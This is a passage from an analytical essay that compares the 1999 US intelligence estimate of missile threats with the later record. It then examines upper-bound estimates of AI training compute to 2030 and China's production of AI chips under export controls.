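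Analysts largely agreed on that tier, but Walpole reported wide disagreement about the other. Some thought Iran was likely to first test an ICBM that could threaten the United States before 2010, and very likely to do so before 2015. Others put the chance at no more than even by 2010 but better than even by 2015, and a third group put it at less than even by 2015. In February 2000, Walpole said that most analysts thought an Iranian test before 2015 was likely and a few did not. Most thought an Iraqi test was unlikely before 2015, while some thought it was likely, and possible even before 2010 with foreign help.

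### First flight in place of deployment

In early 1998 the agencies said with high confidence that they could give five years' warning before a hostile country deployed an ICBM. That October, after the North Korean launch, they adopted an earlier milestone, the first successful flight test, and called it "initial threat availability". The 1999 estimate used the year of the first flight test throughout.

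The council had a sensible reason. The United States and the Soviet Union had tested their missiles many times before deploying large numbers at permanent sites, but a country that only wanted to frighten the United States might test once and keep one or two missiles without ever deploying them that way. North Korea had already fielded a shorter-range missile, the No Dong, after what the Rumsfeld Commission believed was a single successful test.

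But using the first test as the milestone instead of deployment brought every date forward, even though the missiles had not changed. A missile expected to be tested in 2010 and deployed in 2015 now counted as a threat from 2010 instead of 2015. Both the council and Walpole acknowledged that the effect was a few years. Cirincione put it at five, the interval between first test and deployment in earlier estimates. He offered India as evidence for the older rule. India had flown its Agni missile in February 1994 and a longer-range version in 1999, and it had money and a declared intention to deploy, but the missile was still not in production in early 2000.

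Cirincione identified two other changes of standard. The 1999 estimate introduced the "could" standard, and it counted missiles able to reach any part of the 50 states, whereas the 1995 estimate had covered only the 48 contiguous states. Seattle is about 5,000 km from the far end of the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, so a missile with a much shorter range now qualified. He thought the three changes explained almost all of the difference between the estimates, and that foreign programmes had advanced only incrementally.

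He could have added the later end date as a fourth, since the 1995 estimate ran to 2010 and the 1999 one to 2015. Walpole listed this first among the differences and described the extra five years as important ones for development. A later end date makes it easier to forecast that something will happen by then.

The milestone was also loosely defined. In one paragraph of his testimony, Walpole referred to both the first successful flight test and the first projected flight test. The council treated a space launcher as a potential ICBM because the booster is nearly the same. But a missile also needs a re-entry vehicle to protect its warhead on the way down, which a space launch does not test. The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on these definitions.

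### The estimate against the record

North Korea kept to its freeze on long-range flight tests for several years. It launched the larger Taepo Dong-2 in July 2006, but the rocket failed in under a minute. Space launches in 2009 and April 2012 also failed, but in December 2012 a rocket of the same family put a satellite into orbit. North Korea first flew a working ICBM, a different design, in July 2017. Iran put a small satellite into orbit in February 2009. Iraq tested no long-range missile or space rocket after the estimate, and the United States invaded it in 2003.

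| Country | Could test | Likely to test | Tested by the end of 2015 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Taepo Dong-2 at any time | Taepo Dong-2 in 1999, probably as a space launcher, unless politics delayed it | Taepo Dong-2 in 2006 (failed); satellite in orbit in 2012 | Working ICBMs from 2017 |
| Iran | ICBM with a light payload within a few years; with a heavier one in 2005–2010 | Space launcher convertible into an ICBM by 2010; most analysts also expected an ICBM before 2015 | Small space launcher, in orbit in 2009; no ICBM | Larger space launchers; no confirmed ICBM |
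| Iraq | ICBM with a light payload within a few years; with a heavier one in 2005–2010, depending on foreign help | Most analysts expected no ICBM before 2015 | Nothing | Nothing |

A missile with a light payload could carry a few chemical or biological munitions at most. The National Intelligence Council estimated that the re-entry vehicle on a converted Taepo Dong-1 would use about two-thirds of the payload, probably leaving too little weight for an early nuclear weapon. The heavier payload, several hundred kilograms, would have been enough for one.

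If space launchers count, as the agencies intended, a generous score for the estimate is two and a half out of three. The date the agencies thought likely for North Korea was seven years too early, but they had made an exception for political delay, and the freeze accounts for much of the gap. They correctly expected the rocket to fly well before 2015. They were also right that an Iranian space launcher would fly by 2010, though the one that did was far too small to carry several hundred kilograms to America. The majority was right about Iraq.

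If only missiles count, and only successful tests, the estimate's score falls to one out of three. North Korea's first successful test came a year and a half after the 2015 deadline. Iran never tested an ICBM in the period, so the majority was wrong and the few who had put the chance below even were right. Iraq is the only clear success, and the agencies made that forecast while assuming there would be no upheaval of the kind that later took place there. Three countries are too few to measure calibration, but the choice of what to count clearly matters more than any fine judgement about the analysts' skill.

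The agencies completed their next major estimate in December 2001, and it was further from what eventually happened. They now judged that Iran would "most likely" pose an ICBM threat by 2015, instead of "probably". One agency dissented, judging that Iran was unlikely to test an ICBM successfully by then because it would have more failures along the way than the other agencies expected. Walpole told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that he had no confidence in anyone's ability to predict failure that far ahead. Iran had no successful test by 2015, as the dissenting agency had thought likely, but there is no record of the series of failed ICBM tests that agency expected.

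The much-criticised 1995 estimate did better, judged by what it predicted. When its 15-year period ended in November 2010, no new country had a missile that could threaten the 48 contiguous states. The auditors may still have been right that the agencies were too sure, since a forecast can come true even if it deserved only 85% confidence.

The "could" dates are harder to assess. No country beat them, but only North Korea provides much evidence, because it tried to build such missiles. It was able to launch a Taepo Dong-2, as the agencies had said, but none of these rockets worked fully until more than six years after the first launch. This delay supports those who thought a first test was a poor sign of a usable weapon. But North Korea's July 2017 ICBM worked on its first flight, much as the council had warned that a new missile power's ICBM might.

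The commission's five-year estimate has the same problem, and the lack of a start date makes it worse. Greg Thielmann, who had run the missile and proliferation office in the State Department's intelligence bureau, checked the estimate in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* on its fifth anniversary, in 2003. None of the new missile states had tested an ICBM, or even a missile with a range of 3,000 km. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could move, or both. But if the commissioners were only describing capacity, as Garwin maintained, a defender can always reply that the decision had not yet been made. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute without a source inside the government concerned.

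### How "could" crowded out "likely"

The first criticism of the estimate appeared in its own introduction, where the National Intelligence Council noted in brackets that some analysts objected to the prominence given to missiles countries "could" develop. These analysts thought this emphasis gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible.

The summary's layout partly supports them. The key points on Iran and Iraq each begin with two sentences about what the country could test, followed by an indented note on the disagreement about likely dates. However, the list of key points opens with a judgement about what was likely over the next 15 years, which ranks Russia, China and North Korea as the most likely sources of an ICBM threat, Iran as a probable one and Iraq as a possible one. A hurried reader would have seen some ranking by likelihood, but would not have learned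 from that sentence that a "threat" could begin with one test of a space rocket.

Thielmann used Iraq to show what went wrong. The council reported that most analysts believed Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload "in a few years", based on its own failed space launcher or on the Taepo Dong-1. He argued that readers would remember "in a few years" and miss that neither route made much sense and that nobody was predicting either. The council did add that this was less likely than a heavier missile later. It also included the condition an upper bound needs, "if it began development now", but put it at the end of the sentence.

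Thielmann thought the agencies had written this way under pressure. Congress had attacked them for complacency and then for missing the third stage, and he believed they made sure that nobody would outdo them again in forecasting threats. He wrote that a prediction that almost anything could happen is hard to prove wrong, but that officials have more use for knowing what is probable. He had a stake in the argument, since his former bureau had been the only one to dissent in public. In February 2001 the bureau told the Senate that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with missiles in that decade, and only if North Korea ended its freeze on tests.

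Cirincione objected to the word "could" because some people read it as "remotely possible" and others as "will". He also thought the narrow focus on a few poor countries hid a much larger change, the drop in warheads on long-range missiles from more than 9,500 in the Soviet Union in the 1980s to fewer than 5,200 in Russia. The council did report that the Russian force would shrink dramatically, so this criticism, like the others, was about emphasis.

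In 2015, critics went further and argued that the estimate's worst-case thinking, which they also considered politicised, had encouraged an unnecessarily rushed missile defence testing programme. In their view, the United States then deployed its homeland defence too early and planned a larger system in Europe than the threat required, leaving it with a costlier and less effective defence.

The timing fits, but the estimate was one influence among several. Congress had been pressing for missile defence before 1998, and Thielmann mostly blamed the Rumsfeld Commission's report and the North Korean launch, which both came before the estimate. President Clinton postponed a decision to deploy in 2000, when he already had the two-tier estimate. His successor, George W. Bush, announced the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty at the end of 2001. It would be difficult to show that Bush would have kept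 the treaty if the agencies had put the likely dates first.

### The case for publishing the upper bound

Garwin answered the charge about missile defence before the agencies wrote the 1999 estimate. People in arms control had asked him how he could sign a report that strengthened the hardliners' case so much. He replied that analysing a threat should be clearly separate from analysing the response to it, and that the commission had not considered whether missile defence was wise.

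He thought it was unwise. He said an enemy able to build an ICBM and a nuclear warhead could put the warhead inside a large balloon, so that an interceptor would hit the balloon instead of the warhead. An attacker with germ weapons could release them as many small bomblets soon after the rocket finished burning. He accepted the upper bound but rejected the policy that others drew from it, which shows that accepting the bound does not require accepting the policy. The council took a similar view of the technology, judging that countries such as North Korea and Iran could have simple countermeasures ready by the time they tested their missiles.

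Garwin's principle does not resolve every criticism. An assessor who says nothing about policy still has to choose a milestone, a map and an order of presentation, and in this estimate all three affected how near the danger seemed. Under his principle, assessors who honestly report what could happen are not to blame for what others do with the report, provided they can tell that it describes only what is possible.

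The 1998 launch offers better support for the two-tier form. In their 1999 review, the agencies compared the flight with their 1994 forecasts. They had expected both Taepo Dong missiles to be tested years earlier than they were. They had been roughly right about when North Korea would show that it could send a payload to ICBM range, but they had expected it to use the Taepo Dong-2. They had underrated the Taepo Dong-1 because they had not imagined a third stage. An estimate of what was likely would not alone have prepared anyone for that rocket, but an analyst asked for the most North Korea could do with two working stages might have thought of adding another.

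Walpole also told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that in mid-1998 some Russian experts had said he was overestimating North Korea and Iran, and that the danger was hypothetical. A few weeks later, North Korea almost put a satellite into orbit.

Some readers wanted only the upper bound. Jack Spencer (1999) reviewed the new estimate for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*. He found it much better than the 1995 estimate but still less credible than the Rumsfeld Commission's report, partly because the agencies had not considered that a country might base or test its missiles on another country's territory. That is a fair objection to an upper bound, which has to cover every route a country could take. But Spencer presented the commission's report as the more realistic assessment, although the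 commission had not tried to judge what was realistic.

North Korea did eventually build the missiles. By 2025 it had tested some with enough range to reach the whole United States, and that October it displayed a new solid-fuel ICBM, as Lieutenant General Adams told the House Armed Services Committee in 2026. Defenders of the early warnings count this as vindication. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission’s Predictions*, a defence of the Rumsfeld Commission, argued that the commission's findings had held up, but conceded that the threats had taken more than 15 years to develop.

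Whether that is a good record depends on the purpose of the warning. Missile defences take many years to develop, so a government might reasonably want 18 years' warning of a danger. It would also want to know that it had that long, so that it could test the system properly before deploying it. The likely tier was meant to indicate the timing, but the agencies' likely date for North Korea was 1999.

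### The wording since 2025

American agencies still date Iran's possible ICBM by when Iran could build one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's one-page chart *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025) states that Iran could draw on its space launchers to build a "militarily-viable" ICBM by 2035, "should Tehran decide" to do so. A dashed line marks the Iranian capability as potential.

This is more careful than the 1999 wording because it states the condition in the same sentence as the date, and its milestone is a usable weapon instead of a first flight. But it gives no likely date. The Defense Intelligence Agency also made the chart with missile defence in mind. Its press release, *DIA releases ‘Golden Dome’ missile threat assessment* (2025), describes the chart as showing the threats that a sophisticated missile defence would defend against. Golden Dome is President Trump's planned defence system.

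News reports soon dropped the condition. The Japan Times reported that Iran, which had no ICBMs, could field 60 by 2035. In January 2026 The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Iran "will field 60", more than North Korea was expected to have, although the same article quoted the agency's sentence, including "could" and "should Tehran decide".

ODNI used almost the same wording in its 2026 threat assessment, but in the past tense. According to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*, ODNI wrote that before Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation in the Middle East, Iran had developed space launchers that it could use to build a viable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to. In the quoted sentence, ODNI did not estimate how likely Iran was to make that decision.

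## How large a training run could be

Training compute suits an upper-bound estimate because analysts can work it out from things that are hard to hide, such as power stations and chip factories, and because it has grown steadily enough to give a trend line. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model with only rudimentary writing ability.

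The researchers meant the figure as an estimate of what was possible, and they left open whether anyone would pay for such a run. The chips and other equipment would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Four limits on a run in 2030

Epoch AI measured computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2024, performs about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that the researchers expected developers to adopt. They assumed that runs would last two to nine months. They thought each of their ranges had an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

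The researchers based their power estimate on the total capacity of US data centres, which was about 40 gigawatts (GW) in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and banks, would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary internet services and cloud computing would use about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The researchers guessed that the best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, which comes to 8 GW. Chinese developers face a different problem, the supply of chips.

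An H100 draws about 1,700 watts once cooling and supporting equipment are included, and the researchers expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030. For a six-month run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, their assumptions give:

(8e9 W ÷ 1,700 W) × 4 × 2e15 × 0.40 × 1.56e7 s ≈ 2.3e29 FLOP

The 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 11 GW, and at 20% it would get nearly 60 GW. The researchers' range for a single run was 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Most of that range depends on linking data centres in different regions, since they thought one campus could draw only 1 to 5 GW. They found that power would limit a linked run before the data capacity of the links did.

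For chips, they looked at the scarcest steps in manufacturing, making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor. They projected that output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, then subtracted the chips that other companies would own or that would be needed to serve users. Their median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. They also tried an extreme case in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips until 2030. That raised the range from 1e29–5e30 FLOP to 1e30–2e31 FLOP.

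The data estimate relies on a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling. A developer gets the most from its compute by training on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a stock of D tokens can support a run of:

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8e28 FLOP. If developers had only this text, data would limit training runs before power did. The researchers also counted images and video, which they thought might supply nearly as many useful tokens as text, and allowed for some reuse of data. They estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. Compute rises with the square of the data, so this fiftyfold range in tokens becomes a several-thousandfold range in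 FLOP.

The number of tokens an image is worth is close to a guess. The researchers considered values from 2 to 290 and acknowledged that images might do little to improve a model's reasoning. They left out synthetic data, which models generate to train other models. It could relieve a shortage of training data, but they estimated that generating it might double the compute needed.

The last limit is delay. A model learns from data in batches, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. Developers with more chips can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size these bring little benefit. The shortest possible training time is therefore:

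delay per layer × number of layers × number of batches

Larger models have more layers and need more data, so above some size a model cannot finish training in nine months, no matter how many chips the developer has. Epoch AI called this limit the latency wall.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1e28 to 3e29 | A campus can draw 1 to 5 GW |
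| Power, linked sites | 2e28 to 2e30 | Power supply grows about as fast as utilities and analysts forecast |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | Output grows by 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | Images and video add substantially to text |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 | Larger models can use larger batches |

Power is the binding constraint in the central case, followed by chips.

### When the upper bound meets the trend

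The largest training runs in 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP. Six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply this by 4,096, giving 2e29 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's upper bound. No physical limit has to stop the trend before 2030, but setbacks could leave the largest run below the trend, and it could not be above it. The likely estimate should therefore be lower than the trend.

The upper bound is also uncertain. On a logarithmic scale, 2e29 is the exact midpoint of the power range for linked sites. If the true limit was equally likely to be above or below that midpoint, an on-trend run had only an even chance of being feasible, considering power alone. Yet the researchers called such a run "likely" to be feasible, and in one place "very likely".

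The researchers may have been more confident than their range implies because they knew it was conservative. They had used forecasts of how much power utilities would supply to estimate how much utilities could supply. A developer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could get much more. The researchers estimated that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which a company already buying the chips could probably afford. They were less sure about the grid, because transmission lines take about ten years to complete and new US power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect.

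The 2e29 figure is partly an estimate of what is likely rather than what is possible. The 80% share for one run is close to the most a company could spare, but the assumed growth in power supply comes from forecasts of ordinary demand. In 1960 the CIA made the opposite mistake with Soviet missiles, when it assumed a construction programme without serious breakdowns and called the result probable. An upper bound that includes forecast growth rates is more likely to fall near a trend line, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence for either.

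The match also depends on assuming fourfold annual growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Six years at that rate would turn 5e25 into 7.8e29, almost four times the central figure for power but still below the one for chips.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected spending on the largest training run, then added up the power that all the projected runs would need. The total for 2030 was unreasonably high, so the paper lowered its spending projection. Even then, its median scenario had training compute growing 4.6-fold a year, with $200 billion of hardware used for the largest run in 2030. That figure varies mostly with what investors decide. It might be $30 billion if AI progress disappointed them, or $1 trillion if they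 came to expect widespread automation.

### A project on the scale of Apollo

A government could in principle put far more into one run than a company would. In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a model such a programme could train. They imagined that the US government would combine the private sector's AI resources and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year in today's economy. Three years of spending would pay for a run of:

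0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244e9 × 2.2e10 × 0.40 × 2 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year. An H100 provides 2.2e10 FLOP per second for each dollar. The run uses 40% of the chips' rated speed, doubles that speed with 8-bit arithmetic and lasts 100 days.

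The result does not depend much on the rate of hardware improvement. Epoch AI now estimates that computing per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, a rate that would raise the total to about 1.4e29. Utilisation matters more, since halving it to 20% would halve the size of the run. Spending 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would also halve it.

Berg and Ho checked the answer against projected Nvidia sales. They found that a project that took over most of the AI chips in the United States could have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and estimated the training run at 3e29 FLOP. With the same utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic as in their first calculation, those chips would perform only about 1.9e29 FLOP in 100 days, which is close to their overall conclusion of 2e29.

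They described 1.2e29 as about two years ahead of schedule. This is right if the trend starts from 5e25 in mid-2024, because fourfold annual growth would reach 1.2e29 in early 2030. But they estimated that xAI's Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, had used about 4e26. Starting from Grok 3, the trend reaches 1.2e29 in spring 2029, and the project's lead is only about 15 months.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the power needed, 7.4 GW, looks too low. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 29 GW. Two more years of the 40% annual efficiency gains that Berg and Ho assumed would reduce this to about 15 GW, still twice their estimate. They expected the project to draw on 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity due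 in 2027, using a law that lets the government put its own orders first. If the run needs closer to 15 GW, power would limit a single site before chip supply did, and the government would probably have to spread the run across several sites.

An attempt would require more than $700 billion from Congress over three years. The government would have to take or rent most of the country's AI chips from companies that were making money with them. Taiwan's factories would have to keep shipping chips, although Berg and Ho noted that a war over Taiwan was one event that might prompt a national project. Engineers would also need time for trial runs at intermediate sizes before a jump of several hundredfold. Berg and Ho did not predict that any of this would happen.

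The advantage of a national project shrinks with delay. A three-year programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, only a few months before the 2024 trend line reaches 1.2e29. Private companies are also spending more already than Berg and Ho assumed the government would. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put expected AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026. Some of that pays for leases and existing systems, but the total is almost three times Apollo's share of GDP. The government could still pool the country's computing resources, which Berg and Ho thought would by itself make the largest project four or five times bigger, equivalent to about a year of growth.

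### Chips and power since 2024

The supply of AI hardware has grown faster than in Epoch AI's 2024 central case. Epoch estimated that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need up to 20 million H100-equivalents and that one developer might get about 20% of the world's supply, so the run would require a world supply of about 100 million by 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, three times the figure a year earlier. The amount added each year is growing about 2.5-fold annually. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, about three years early.

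Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. This single supplier's shipments for one quarter exceed OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

Power capacity is also growing faster than the 2024 estimate implied. By that estimate, the best-supplied company would have about 10 GW for AI in 2030. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company expected to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. The 2026 and 2027 figures are forecasts and plans, and large construction projects often finish late. But even if OpenAI reached its target two years late, in 2029, it would still have the roughly 10 GW that the 2024 study implied for 2030.

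If OpenAI has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and gets no more computing per watt than it did in 2025, it would have about 11 million H100-equivalents. A single six-month run using all of them in 8-bit arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, would reach about 1.4e29 FLOP by mid-2028. That is slightly more than the whole US government could do in Berg and Ho's first calculation. The fourfold trend would reach only 1.3e28 FLOP by then, and the fivefold trend about 3e28.

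The size of near-term training runs is easier to bound because data centres take years to build. A gigawatt-scale one takes about 2.1 years, so almost any that will open before 2029 is already under construction. In the 1960s, US analysts counting Soviet missile launchers could likewise bound the total more easily for dates nearer than the time it took to build one. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028. Using 8-bit arithmetic, Hyperion could then complete a run of about 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days, or about 7e28 FLOP in nine months. A much larger run in early 2028 would have to use several sites, or one that Epoch AI has missed.

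### What developers have trained

The largest runs that outsiders know about have grown less steadily than the hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP. At release, it was more than twice the value of either trend line from 2024. Fourteen months later, the fourfold line had reached about 9e26 and the fivefold line about 1.5e27, so the largest known run was below both.

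This may be partly because the records are incomplete. Epoch AI has little information about the training compute of closed models since early 2025, and a developer with more than a million chips could easily have trained something larger than Grok 4 without publishing how much compute it used.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best example of a developer choosing a smaller training run than it could have done. According to the article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend set by earlier GPT models. That is about 290,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 390,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so it could have done the run, but only by giving up most of its other work.

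GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Some of the largest models were not the best. Epoch AI expected the gap between the best models and the largest runs to close, because developers were expanding post-training so quickly that it would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is too little public information to check the forecast.

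Developers use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI. That was a little over a third of what it spent on compute for research and development (R&D), but by 2025 the split was roughly even. Denain and Wu found that only about a tenth of that R&D spending in 2024 went to final training runs.

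These shares allow a rough estimate of likely training compute to compare with the upper bound. OpenAI's capacity averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents over 2025. If half went to research, a tenth of that half went to final runs, and utilisation was 40%, the year's final runs would total about 6e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, spread across every model OpenAI released. If OpenAI had instead used all the chips it had at the end of the year for one 100-day run, it could have reached 6e27 FLOP, ten times as much. The true total may be somewhat higher than 6e26, because the tenth is a share of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

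A single run can still use a large share of a company's chips for a few months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in mid-2024, so the run may have used between a fifth and a half of them. The 80% share that Epoch AI assumed for 2030 would be unusual but not absurd.

Users are now competing harder for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. Chips that a developer moves to a giant training run can't serve paying customers, so attempting the upper bound means giving up more revenue as models become more useful.

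### Time, money and the 2030 figure

Developers have also been making training runs larger by making them longer, but this will soon stop helping. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But a long run locks a developer into old chips and methods, and eventually a rival that starts later with better ones will catch up. Epoch AI put the longest sensible run at about nine months and expected developers to reach that length around 2027, though possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

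Money is not yet an obstacle for the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

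The supply of AI chips could become a limit on training runs before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so for now their compute can grow faster than the world total if they take a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. To keep up fourfold growth, capital spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

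The 2024 study therefore still holds as an estimate of what is possible, though its figure of 2e29 FLOP for 2030 now looks low. If OpenAI's plans for power are even roughly right, a determined company could come close to that by 2028. The study's ranking of the constraints is less certain. A run of 1.4e29 FLOP would need more data than the text on the indexed web, which is enough for 8e28 FLOP, so data could become the limit before power does unless images, synthetic data and post-training fill the gap.

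2e29 FLOP is harder to defend as a forecast of what developers will do. Starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP at the end of 2026, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2e29 by the end of 2030. If it grew fourfold in 2027 and threefold a year after that, as the leading companies had less room to expand, it would reach only about 5e28. But if a developer has already trained a model with 2e27 FLOP without disclosing it, the same growth would take the largest run to just over 2e29.

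## What Chinese developers could build with the chips they can get

Since October 2022 the US government has banned exports of the best American AI chips to China. It later restricted the memory these chips need, and the United States and its allies also limit sales of chipmaking machines. Electricity matters much less than the supply of chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it cannot turn the surplus into useful computing without more advanced chips and memory. An estimate of what Chinese developers could build therefore starts with the number of chips they can get.

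### From wafers to finished chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. SMIC prints processors on silicon discs called wafers, then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process at least 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. This capacity is shared among all of SMIC's customers, and SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share because phone chips were better business.

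Many dies have defects, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gave the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. If 70% of those dies worked, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same density of defects. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and on the same assumption about 18% of them would work. A standard wafer has room for about 80. Epoch AI also assumed that 80% of chips survive packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one unit. That gives:

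80 dies × 0.18 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 0.80 ≈ 6 chips per wafer

At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC could supply processors for about 1.4 million 910Cs a year. Huawei's real yield may be better or worse than this estimate assumes. Tom's Hardware reported that only about one in five dies made for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, met its targets.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, has two dies of only about 400 mm². The same arithmetic gives about 20 chips per wafer. Each chip is slower than a 910C, but a wafer of them provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took the slower chip as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. They may well have been, but a smaller die was also a sensible way to get more computing power from their output.

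Each chip also needs memory, and the best kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

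Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Epoch largely agrees with Patel and colleagues about Chinese HBM, which it expects to supply only 240,000 of them. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the US restrictions or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 would probably use slower memory of the kind found in phones. Patel and colleagues had ruled out slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed a chip that uses it for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt and memory speed matters less. Their upper bound was too low because it excluded chips with this memory.

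Some reports of Huawei's plans count dies and others count chips, so their figures aren't directly comparable. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned to raise output to as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some it already had. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips.

| Stage | Estimate for 2026 | Kind of figure |
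|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers, all customers | 60,000 a month | Capacity |
| Processors, if memory were unlimited | More than 5 million 910Cs | Capacity |
| Chinese-made HBM | 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Expected output |
| Huawei's reported plan | Up to 1.6 million dies | Target |
| Finished Ascend chips | 1.5 million | Expected output |

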